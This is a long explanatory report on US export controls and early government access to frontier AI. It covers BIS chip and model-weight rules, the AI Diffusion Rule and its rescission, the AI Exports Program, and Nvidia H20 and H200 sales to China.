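# US export controls and early government access as influences on who can use frontier AI models

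## How US agencies can decide who uses a frontier model

Export controls are laws that restrict which goods, software and technical knowledge can leave a country, and who can receive them. The United States has used them for decades to keep products with military uses away from its adversaries. Since October 2022, it has applied them increasingly broadly to the chips that train and run AI. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the aim as limiting the computing power that companies headquartered in China can obtain for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day.

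In June 2026 the US government went beyond restricting chips and ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two named models. Federal agencies also test some new models before their public release and influence which organisations get access first. Congress has passed no law on who may use an AI model, so the agencies rely on the general export powers Congress has given them and on arrangements that developers accept more or less willingly.

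### From chips to users

Developers train frontier models in data centres with many thousands of specialised chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. During training, the chips process vast amounts of text and other data and adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, alter it or remove its safeguards. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The leading American companies mostly keep their best weights on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API). The customer sends a question over the internet, the developer's chips compute an answer, and the customer receives only that answer.

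The sale of chips is the easiest part of this chain for a government to control, because chips are physical goods that have to cross a border and few companies design the best ones. But a Chinese developer can use American chips without bringing them into China, for instance by renting time on them in a Malaysian data centre. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls on civilian goods with military uses, issued a rule against such rentals that works by controlling the chips. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer the chips if it knows that they will serve a data centre providing large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.

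A model's weights are a file, and sending a file abroad counts as an export, just as shipping goods does. In its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. It announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed the control on weights. Open-weight models are even harder to control, because BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* excludes published information and software from the export rules. Once a developer has posted its weights publicly, BIS has little left to license.

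A developer can refuse particular customers or whole countries access to a running model, and the government can press or order it to do so, although lawyers dispute whether answering a foreigner's question over the internet is an export. One reason officials care about API access is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The copier sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers (and any written reasoning that comes with them), and trains its own model to produce similar text. Because the copier doesn't need the original weights, some of a model's abilities can spread abroad even if its weights stay in the United States. The copy usually has only part of the original's ability, but distillation saves the copier much of the work of finding out how to build that ability.

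The government can also influence when a developer releases a model. The export rules don't set release dates, so the government relies mainly on getting early access to models and on the requests it then makes of the developer.

### How export control works

BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and exercises it through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An exporter first determines whether the EAR apply to its product. They cover everything in the United States, everything of American origin wherever it is located, and some foreign products, such as Nvidia chips made in Taiwan, that contain controlled American parts or are made directly from American technology.

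Not every export that falls under the EAR needs a licence. The exporter has to check whether its product is on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a five-character code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The entry for advanced AI chips is 3A090, where 3 stands for electronics and A for hardware. The short-lived entry for model weights was 4E091, where 4 stands for computers and E for technology. Products that fall under the EAR but aren't on the list are labelled EAR99 and can usually be exported without a licence.

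Each entry on the list comes with reasons for control. For many entries, the exporter then consults a chart of countries, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains in its *Control Policy*. The main reason given for AI chips is "regional stability". BIS also sorts countries into lettered groups. The most important for AI is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China (and with it Hong Kong). The chip rules name Macau separately and treat it much the same way. The destinations that require a licence can change quickly. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the fastest chips needed a licence for every destination. The November 2026 rule went back to particular country groups and added five more countries by name.

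#### Measuring a chip

Entry 3A090 defines the chips it covers by their performance, so that a new product falls under control without anyone having to add its name. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations across all its processing units, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. These operations are most of what a chip does when it trains or runs a model. The industry counts each one as two operations, which is why the formula has a 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number.

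Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training since 2023, performs about 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second. ("Dense" excludes a shortcut that skips zeros and doubles the figure in some advertising.) The industry's factor of 2 is already in that number, so it remains only to multiply by the bit length:

TPP = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The H100 runs about half as fast at 16 bits as at 8, so its speed multiplied by bit length is the same. Speed is weighted by bit length so that a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting it at one precision instead of another.

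The higher of the two tiers in 3A090 begins at a TPP of 4,800, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also falls into that tier if its "performance density", roughly its TPP divided by its area, is 5.92 or more. This second test covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. Neither figure measures memory, which matters a good deal for running models, so BIS has had to account for it by other means.

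#### Controls on use, and licences

A product can also need a licence because of who the buyer is or what the buyer will do with it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.1 General provisions* introduces these prohibitions, which can apply to products that would otherwise need no licence. *EAR Part 744*, by BIS officials Tongele, Johnson and colleagues, lists uses that include nuclear work, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and military intelligence. Whether the prohibitions apply depends largely on what the exporter knows, and in export law "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable.

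The November 2026 rule on rented chips is a control of this sort. It applies above a total of 12,000,000 TPP, which by the arithmetic above is about 760 H100s, a small cluster for frontier training. Morrison Foerster notes that this total can be spread over several linked data centres.

When an exporter needs a licence, the outcome depends heavily on the standard of review. Under a presumption of denial, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refuses by default, and few companies apply. Under case-by-case review, BIS and other agencies weigh each application on its facts. The government can therefore open or close a market without changing the list of controlled items. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports to China of chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from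 a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. BIS gave Nvidia's H200 as an example. The chip still needed a licence for China, but Nvidia now had some chance of getting one.

BIS can make changes like this immediately. Most federal agencies have to propose a rule, take comments and wait before it binds anyone, but ECRA exempts BIS from those steps. The January 2026 rule took effect the day it was published, as did the rule on rented chips, which allowed 60 days for comments afterwards.

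#### Deemed exports and private letters

Under the EAR, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States makes a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. A company can release technology by explaining it aloud or by letting a foreign engineer inspect material that reveals it. Sharing a password, knowing it will release controlled technology, requires the same authorisation as sharing the technology itself. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so a control on model weights or the methods behind them could affect a developer's own staff as well as its customers.

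The definition covers source code, which programmers write, but not object code, which machines run. The dispute over API access arises because chatbot users ordinarily see neither the source code nor the model's weights.

BIS can require a licence for a certain export without issuing a public rule, by sending a company what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Just Security, 2026) describes this as a power over activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction, and BIS's regulations attach similar powers to some military uses. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, and public restrictions have often followed. Because the government does not publish the letters, a company's competitors and customers may not know what it has to do or why, and outsiders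 have little chance to test the government's reasoning. This secrecy mattered much more once Commerce used a private order in June 2026 to restrict Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Breaking any of these rules can bring heavy penalties. Under the U.S. Code, a person who wilfully violates ECRA faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. Civil fines do not require wilfulness. In January 2025, the maximum civil fine was $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was higher, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties*. BIS can also deny a company its export privileges, which bars the company from any transaction under the EAR and bars others from taking part in such transactions with it. To stop an imminent violation, BIS can impose this ban for 180 days without first hearing from the company. The ban is probably a greater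 threat than the fines to a business that depends on chips and customers around the world.

### Early access, orders and requests

Early access means that a developer lets the government, and sometimes a few chosen organisations, use a model before its wider release. Testers can look for dangerous abilities, especially hacking, and defenders can fix their software before attackers can use the model. Under Executive Order 14409, a model that passes a threshold of cyber capability in classified tests becomes a "covered frontier model", and the organisations that may use it before others are "trusted partners". Anyone who helps choose the trusted partners therefore also helps decide which organisations have to wait for access.

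Several agencies take part. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is in the Commerce Department, like BIS, tests AI models and is the developers' usual point of contact. The National Security Agency, the country's signals intelligence service, has classified knowledge of hacking that CAISI lacks. The Office of the National Cyber Director advises the president on cybersecurity and coordinates policy across departments. The Treasury's clearest interest is in the financial system, since banks are an obvious target for anyone with a capable hacking model.

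These bodies' power depends on whether they are giving an order or making a request. A published rule, a refused licence and an "is informed" letter all bind the company, and violations can be penalised under ECRA. If an official asks a developer to share a model, postpone a release or leave a customer off a list, the developer can in principle refuse. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot oblige a private company to do anything unless a statute authorises it.

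In practice, a developer that refuses early access may face consequences. The Department of Commerce, which requests this access through CAISI, can also restrict exports through BIS, and a developer is unlikely to forget this when deciding whether to agree. Other departments can also apply pressure. Just Security noted that the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026. A legally voluntary arrangement can therefore be much less voluntary in practice, and outsiders often can't easily tell when this is the case.

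Agencies do not always divide their work as the law would suggest. BIS announced the November 2026 rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) and stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, had written it. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

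The "super intelligence" in the title of that announcement means artificial intelligence, not machines that surpass human beings, which is the usual sense. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", which the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Federal agencies now write "super intelligence", or "SI", on their websites and in their reports and policy documents. The president's science adviser got 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026), but the order did not change the definitions in existing law. The "advanced super intelligence (SI) chips" in the November announcement are the same AI chips that BIS had controlled since 2022.

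## The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

In the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It was the first export rule to cover both advanced chips and the weights of frontier models worldwide. It took effect on January 13, 2025, though companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it. Earlier controls aimed to keep even small numbers of chips away from China and other adversaries, while the new rule dealt with large numbers of chips going to all other countries. BIS had concluded that a big cluster in a third country could train a dangerous model, and that the chips or the model might then reach an adversary.

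### Three groups of countries

The rule required a licence to export the fastest chips to any country. It relaxed or tightened that requirement depending on where the buyer was and where its ultimate parent company was headquartered.

The most favoured group consisted of the United States and 18 partners: Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, Norway and ten European Union members (Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland). BIS chose places whose governments already took steps against diversion, meaning the movement of controlled goods to a forbidden buyer. Companies based there could buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would not pass the chips to companies from outside the group, or rent them to such companies to train the most advanced models.

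The rule kept the existing presumption of denial for Macau and the arms-embargoed countries of Group D:5. It also treated a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany as Chinese.

Every other country, about 120 in all according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, fell into a middle group. This group included close partners of the United States, such as Mexico, Switzerland, Poland and Israel (Fortune, 2025). It also split the EU's single market, since it contained 17 of the 27 member states. Most of the rule's provisions concerned these middle countries.

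### What the middle group could buy

BIS set a cap of 790,000,000 TPP on the chips it would license to each middle country from 2025 to 2027. At about 15,800 TPP for an H100, the arithmetic is:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

BIS would presume approval for exports below the cap and refuse those above it. The cap was the same for every country, so India and Malta had equal allowances. A government that gave the United States satisfactory assurances about protecting the chips could have its cap raised by up to 100%.

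Only chips sold under licence counted towards the cap. A company could also receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The seller had to ship directly to the owner and notify BIS of any consignment above roughly 200 H100s. The operative text, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), defines the owner as the ultimate parent company. A firm therefore couldn't multiply its allowance through subsidiaries, though it might have been able to do so through front companies with no visible connection to one another.

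Larger buyers could seek approval as a "validated end user", a data centre owner that BIS had vetted in advance. The national version covered one company in one country. The universal version was open only to companies from the United States and its 18 partners, and let them build data centres in any country outside Group D:5 and Macau under a single authorisation.

| Route for chips to a middle country | Limit in TPP | Approximate H100s |
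|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per company per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, per country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licences, with government assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| National validated end user, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |
| Universal validated end user | a share of the company's own chips | depends on the company |

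BIS set the national figures so that the clusters they allowed would be about 12 months, or one model generation, behind those it expected the best models to need. Universal validated end users instead faced limits on location. They could put at most 25% of their computing power in countries outside the favoured group, and at most 7% in any one of those countries. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have placed 70,000 in Poland, more than Poland's entire cap for ordinary licences.

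Validated status came with security conditions. An outside assessor had to certify each year that the data centres met a demanding federal standard for cloud services. Server areas could not have windows, and the site needed either 24-hour guard patrols or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response. Operators had to screen their staff, remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from their supply chains, and report their chips to BIS twice a year.

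National applicants also had to show how they would prove that the chips had stayed in the country. AGORA's text suggests measuring how long a signal takes to travel between the data centre and nearby secure servers. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on how far the chips can be from those servers.

### The control on weights

The rule added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List to cover the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. BIS chose training computation as the measure because it tends to rise with a model's abilities and developers could apply it before anyone had tested the model. BIS said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It did not control models below the threshold because their weights were already in many countries and foreign developers had comparable models.

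The threshold sat within reach of the chip caps. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. If a training run achieves 40% of that, a plausible figure for a large cluster, then 50,000 H100s working together would take:

10^26 ÷ (50,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 5,000,000 seconds, or about 58 days

A country that put its whole cap into one cluster could thus have trained a model just large enough to fall under 4E091. The caps were meant to keep the middle group behind a fast-moving frontier, and could not by themselves stop it from training models at 10^26 operations. BIS separately barred validated end users from training such a model outside the favoured countries, or for a customer from outside them, without permission.

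Sending controlled weights abroad required a licence, and BIS would apply a presumption of denial to any company from outside the favoured group. It justified this strictness on the grounds that weights are easy to copy and copies cannot be recalled, so one theft could give a terrorist organisation permanent use of a model. Companies from the favoured group could store weights in most countries without a licence if the facility met the security standards. They could also let their regular foreign employees work with the weights, which removed the deemed-export problem for most AI developers' staff.

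If a developer abroad used controlled American chips to train a closed model above the threshold, the model's weights also fell under US export law, wherever they were. BIS also warned cloud providers that if an American subsidiary of a company from outside the favoured group trained a large model on rented chips in the United States, they should ask whether it planned to send the weights abroad.

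#### Published weights and the moving threshold

The rule exempted published weights, however much computation had gone into training them. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations and judged that, for now, the benefits of open models outweighed their risks. Small research groups could use them to study safety and defend against cyberattacks, and small companies could adapt them to uses such as translation.

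Given this exemption, it made little sense to restrict a closed model weaker than an open-weight model anyone could download, since an adversary would have no reason to steal the closed one. BIS therefore let the threshold rise with the best open-weight model. It exempted a closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match that open-weight model on a range of widely used benchmarks. For example, if matching the best open-weight model would take 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would be exempt, even though it exceeded the original threshold.

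Developers could also train an open-weight model further without making it subject to export controls, as long as the additional training used no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the moving threshold, whichever was higher.

The moving threshold would have been awkward to apply because the number of operations needed to match a given model depends on the training methods, and developers keep the best methods secret. A company could classify its own model, consult guidance from the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS to decide. The law firm ArentFox Schiff joked in *The Parting Blow* that the comparison might give readers a headache or nightmares. A more basic limit was that the rule would cover fewer closed models as open-weight models improved, and it included no plan to slow open-weight development.

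#### Why BIS left API access alone

The rule put no new restrictions on APIs or applications, because the Bureau of Industry and Security wanted foreigners to keep using American models while the weights stayed in secure places. API access also left the developer's safeguards in place. The rule let validated end users rent out chips for running models, and the bureau promised not to restrict this unless the government put equivalent limits on computing inside the United States.

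BIS worried that someone might copy the weights out through a connection intended for other purposes, so operators had to limit how much data could leave through any interface with access to controlled weights. If the permitted rate was high enough to extract the weights within six months, the interface had to be a narrow, closely reviewed API. For weights that fill one terabyte, the threshold is about 63 kilobytes per second. These requirements protected the weights from being copied but did not protect against distillation.

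### The arguments for and against

BIS's first argument for the rule was that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in countries without controls to buy restricted chips. A worldwide licence requirement would let officials see who was buying chips and where they went. The caps also gave buyers a reason to cooperate, because a company that wanted more chips could accept inspections and better security, and its government could offer assurances. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the policy would "help build a trusted technology ecosystem around the world" (Fox Business, *Nvidia pushes back on Biden admin's 'misguided' AI order*).

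BIS also expected that keeping the largest clusters in the United States and allied countries would give the government time to study each generation of models, and developers time to build safeguards, before the weights and the means to train similar models spread. That argument depends on how long the lead lasts. If rivals catch up within months, the government and developers gain little time, and the cost to American exporters is the same.

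Nvidia vice president Ned Finkle replied in a statement that called the rule "sweeping overreach" and complained that officials had drafted its more than 200 pages in secret. He argued that the country's lead in computing had grown because Washington had stayed out of the design and sale of mainstream computers. Nvidia earned more from chips sold abroad than at home, according to Fortune (2025), which added that Microsoft and Oracle had also lobbied against the rule. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned that American chipmakers would lose strategic markets.

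The complaint about secrecy was partly justified, although BIS allowed 120 days for comments before companies had to comply. BIS could answer the complaint about markets by pointing out that small orders needed no licence and that the rule widened an existing exception for less powerful chips and chips not meant for data centres. Few buyers had a good alternative in early 2025 either, as Nvidia held over 80% of the market for AI processors, according to Fortune. But such a shortage can be temporary, and a three-year cap would have encouraged customers to look for other suppliers. BIS never enforced the caps, so it is not known how many would have done so.

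Cloud companies faced location limits as well as paperwork. BIS accepted that American developers might need large clusters abroad and might need to store models near foreign customers. A universal authorisation would have spared cloud companies from applying for separate licences in each country, and BIS aimed to decide complete applications within 30 days where appropriate. The companies would still have had to give 180 days' notice before shipping chips to a new site, which was a long time in such a fast-growing business.

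Governments in the middle group also protested, and their complaint seems the strongest. The rule restricted American cloud companies in these countries less than it restricted most local buyers. A local company could escape the national cap by becoming a validated end user, but this also required an arrangement between its government and Washington. If either government withdrew, the company could lose its status. A country planning its own AI industry would have had to trust several future US administrations to keep the arrangement.

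### Rescission and what it left uncontrolled

On May 13, 2025, two days before the main compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. In a press release quoted in the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, it said the rule had "stifled American innovation". BIS issued three guidance documents on chips the same day. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, the administration was now asking exporters to check their customers more carefully while opening the way to AI deals with countries that would have faced caps.

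However, the worldwide licence requirement and entry 4E091 stayed in the EAR for another 18 months after the announcement, and exporters relied on BIS's word that it would not apply them. BIS formally removed them only in November 2026, through its rule on rented chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which states that the Diffusion Rule had "never been enforced".

Older rules still restricted chip sales to China, but the rescission removed the government's only list-based control on the weights of general-purpose frontier models. To restrict a particular model, the government had to use controls on users and uses or send private letters, as it did in June 2026. The Harvard Law Review notes that, after the rescission, Commerce was unlikely to have been able to base that order on a classification for the models.

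Keeping 4E091 would have filled only part of this gap, because the entry would have let BIS stop a developer from sending its weights to a foreign company but was not written to prevent foreigners from querying a model over the internet.

### The American AI Exports Program

The Trump administration replaced the caps with an effort to increase AI exports. Executive Order 14320 of July 23, 2025, directed the Commerce Department to promote "full-stack" packages of American AI abroad, and the department launched the American AI Exports Program on October 21, according to the law firm Baker Botts. A full-stack package combines chips and other hardware with data systems, models, cybersecurity and industry-specific applications. The administration hopes that countries that buy the whole system from American companies will be less likely to depend on Chinese companies.

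Consortia of companies submit the packages. Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*, a "pre-set" consortium offers a standing package that US officials can present to foreign buyers. An "on-demand" consortium forms around a particular deal and needs to supply only the parts that deal requires, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's website for the programme.

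Companies could propose pre-set packages from April 1 to June 30, 2026, and they submitted 78, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Commerce official David Fogel said this was three times what the department had expected, as the news agency IANS reported in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials also warned that Commerce and the State Department were short of staff for the growing work of promoting exports.

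In November 2026 Commerce selected 33 consortia for what it now called the American SI Exports Program. According to Stan (2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*), one of them included Salesforce, the business software company, and selection brought priority in export reviews. Other government help remained conditional even for selected consortia (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia*).

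By late November the programme had produced a list of approved packages and a promise of faster reviews. Applications for specific export deals were not due to open until November 30, according to Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026), so it was too early to judge the programme by its sales.

Even a large volume of sales would not show whether the AI exports programme works. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argued that the government risked approving deals that companies would have pursued anyway, and urged it to use the programme as a tool of foreign policy. The 78 applications are weak evidence against this concern, because companies have good reason to seek faster reviews and official backing for sales they already expect to make.

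## Sales of Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips to China

The American AI Exports Program was aimed at allies and partners, but the Trump administration also reopened part of the Chinese market. It first allowed Nvidia to sell the H20, a chip designed to comply with the export rules, and then the H200, which is almost seven times as fast. By the end of May 2026, BIS had approved nearly 900,000 chips for Chinese buyers. Few seem to have reached mainland China, mostly because the Chinese government would not let them in.

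### A chip made to fit the rules

Under the first controls, in October 2022, a chip needed a licence for China if its arithmetic speed, weighted by bit length as in today's TPP, reached 4,800 and it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia kept selling to China by slowing the connection between chips. Its H800 had about the same arithmetic speed as the H100, and Chinese developers could buy it legally until October 2023, when BIS dropped the connection test and added the performance density test.

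Nvidia then designed the H20, which performs 296 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second:

TPP = 296 × 8 = 2,368

The H20 fell outside the lower tier of entry 3A090 because its TPP was about 1% below the 2,400 threshold for most data centre chips. BIS had set no limit on memory speed, and Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100.

In April 2025 the US government privately told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect. It took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use, and said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s.

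The administration changed its mind within three months. In July Nvidia said officials had assured it of licences. Wccftech's *House CCP Committee's Chair* reported that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, objected that the H20 had played a significant part in the rise of DeepSeek and other Chinese AI companies. In August Trump said Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. The legal basis was doubtful, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and ECRA forbids fees for licence applications. Nvidia told investors that the government had not published any regulation implementing the arrangement.

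The arrangement can't have raised much. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. H20 sales were about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call, and 15% of that is $7.5 million. Nvidia's total revenue that quarter was $57 billion, its finance chief Colette Kress said on the *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

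### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip and AMD its MI325X chip to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to the legal news service JD Supra. He said the policy would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. BIS set the conditions for case-by-case review in a January 2026 rule.

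To qualify, an exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. The rule also limits the total computing power of each product sent to China and Macau to half of what American customers have received since the product went on sale, so the limit rises as American customers receive more. If they had received two million H200s, for example, Nvidia could send up to one million to China and Macau.

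The exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for military or intelligence use, describe the security of the buyer's site, and list any customers in China or seven other countries who will use the chips remotely. An American laboratory with no financial stake in the deal must test samples from every shipment to check that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. The Bureau of Industry and Security can disqualify a laboratory at any time, for any reason.

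The 25% charge is a separate import tariff that took effect alongside the BIS rule and uses the same performance thresholds, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). The tariff applies to H200s sold to China, which are made in Taiwan, because the easier review covers only exports from the United States. Applications to ship the same chips to China from anywhere else still face a presumption of denial, as the law firm Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes. Nvidia therefore had to bring the chips into the United States, have them tested, pay the tariff and then export them to China. In form, at least, the government taxed the import and charged nothing for the licence or the export.

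#### Which chips pass

To qualify under the rule, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read data from its memory, below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
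| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, far exceeds both limits. The MI325X is less than 1% below the TPP limit, which suggests that BIS set the limit so that this chip would qualify.

Bandwidth matters because of the way a language model writes. It produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights and each takes up one byte, so that the chip must read 70 gigabytes per token. For a single user, the highest possible speeds are:

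H20: 4,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 57 tokens per second

H200: 4,800 ÷ 70 ≈ 69 tokens per second

B200: 8,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 114 tokens per second

The H100, with a bandwidth of 3,350 gigabytes per second, would reach only 48, even though its TPP is more than six times the H20's. A limit on TPP alone would therefore have missed much of what makes a chip useful for running models.

Arithmetic speed matters more when a chip serves many people at once, because it can read the weights once and use them to write a token for each user. Each token takes about two operations per weight, or 140 billion in this example, so the H20 can't produce more than about 2,100 tokens per second however many people use it. It reaches that limit with about 37 simultaneous users, while the H200 reaches its own limit with about 206. Real systems also have to read each user's conversation from memory, which makes bandwidth more important.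 Training depends mostly on arithmetic and on the connections between chips, so the H20 was decent for running models but poor for training them, whereas the H200 is good at both.

### Approvals and deliveries in 2026

BIS normally keeps licence applications confidential. On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under ECRA to publish records for December 2025 to May 2026. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). If all the approved chips were H200s, they would be more than 17 times the three-year cap the Diffusion Rule set for ordinary licences to a country such as India.

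The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, together 31% of the total. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that over 30% of the chips had gone to such companies, in a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). However, the records are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), so they do not show that these companies received the chips. BIS had also approved some companies' licences before the Pentagon listed them, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

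Other reports raise doubts about how carefully BIS checked the buyers. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. The House committee said that Nvidia had asked to use possible smuggling fronts for some of its sales. A New York Times investigation, summarised in Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), found that Commerce had approved a Beijing company to assemble H200 servers even though it had an empty office and ties to a blacklisted firm. In response to the release of the records, Commerce said that its rule imposes significant additional security requirements on applicants. But many of those requirements are certifications by the exporter, which provide little protection if nobody checks them.

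Deliveries were much slower than approvals. Reuters reported in May that Washington had cleared about ten companies to buy the H200 but that none had received any. On July 14 Kessler told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government. Officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited quantities for training, and wanted them to prioritize Chinese processors for running models. The Information reported that approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

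ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s under Chinese import licences in August. In *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, James (2026) reported for Tom's Hardware that most of the chips each company could buy under US licences had to stay outside the mainland. This requirement probably explains why so many chips ended up in Hong Kong. US export law treats the city as part of China, so a licence for China covers deliveries there. A Chinese company that wanted to put its H200s in Malaysia would still face a presumption of denial.

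By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, two people told Reuters, and several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, which show $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China in the quarter to October 25. For 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each, far below any plausible price. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the chips as sales to China, or the estimate is too high.

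On November 17 Nvidia announced that it had stopped these shipments. Kress, now interim chief executive, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to the Reuters story in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Her predecessor Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned the previous week in a scandal that renewed calls in Washington for a harder line on China. Nvidia also created a board committee on national security and export controls, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported. Nvidia's forecast for the quarter that includes December assumed no licensed sales to China. The January rule remained in force, so Nvidia still had permission to sell the chips, though Beijing was mostly not letting them in.

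### From chips to available models

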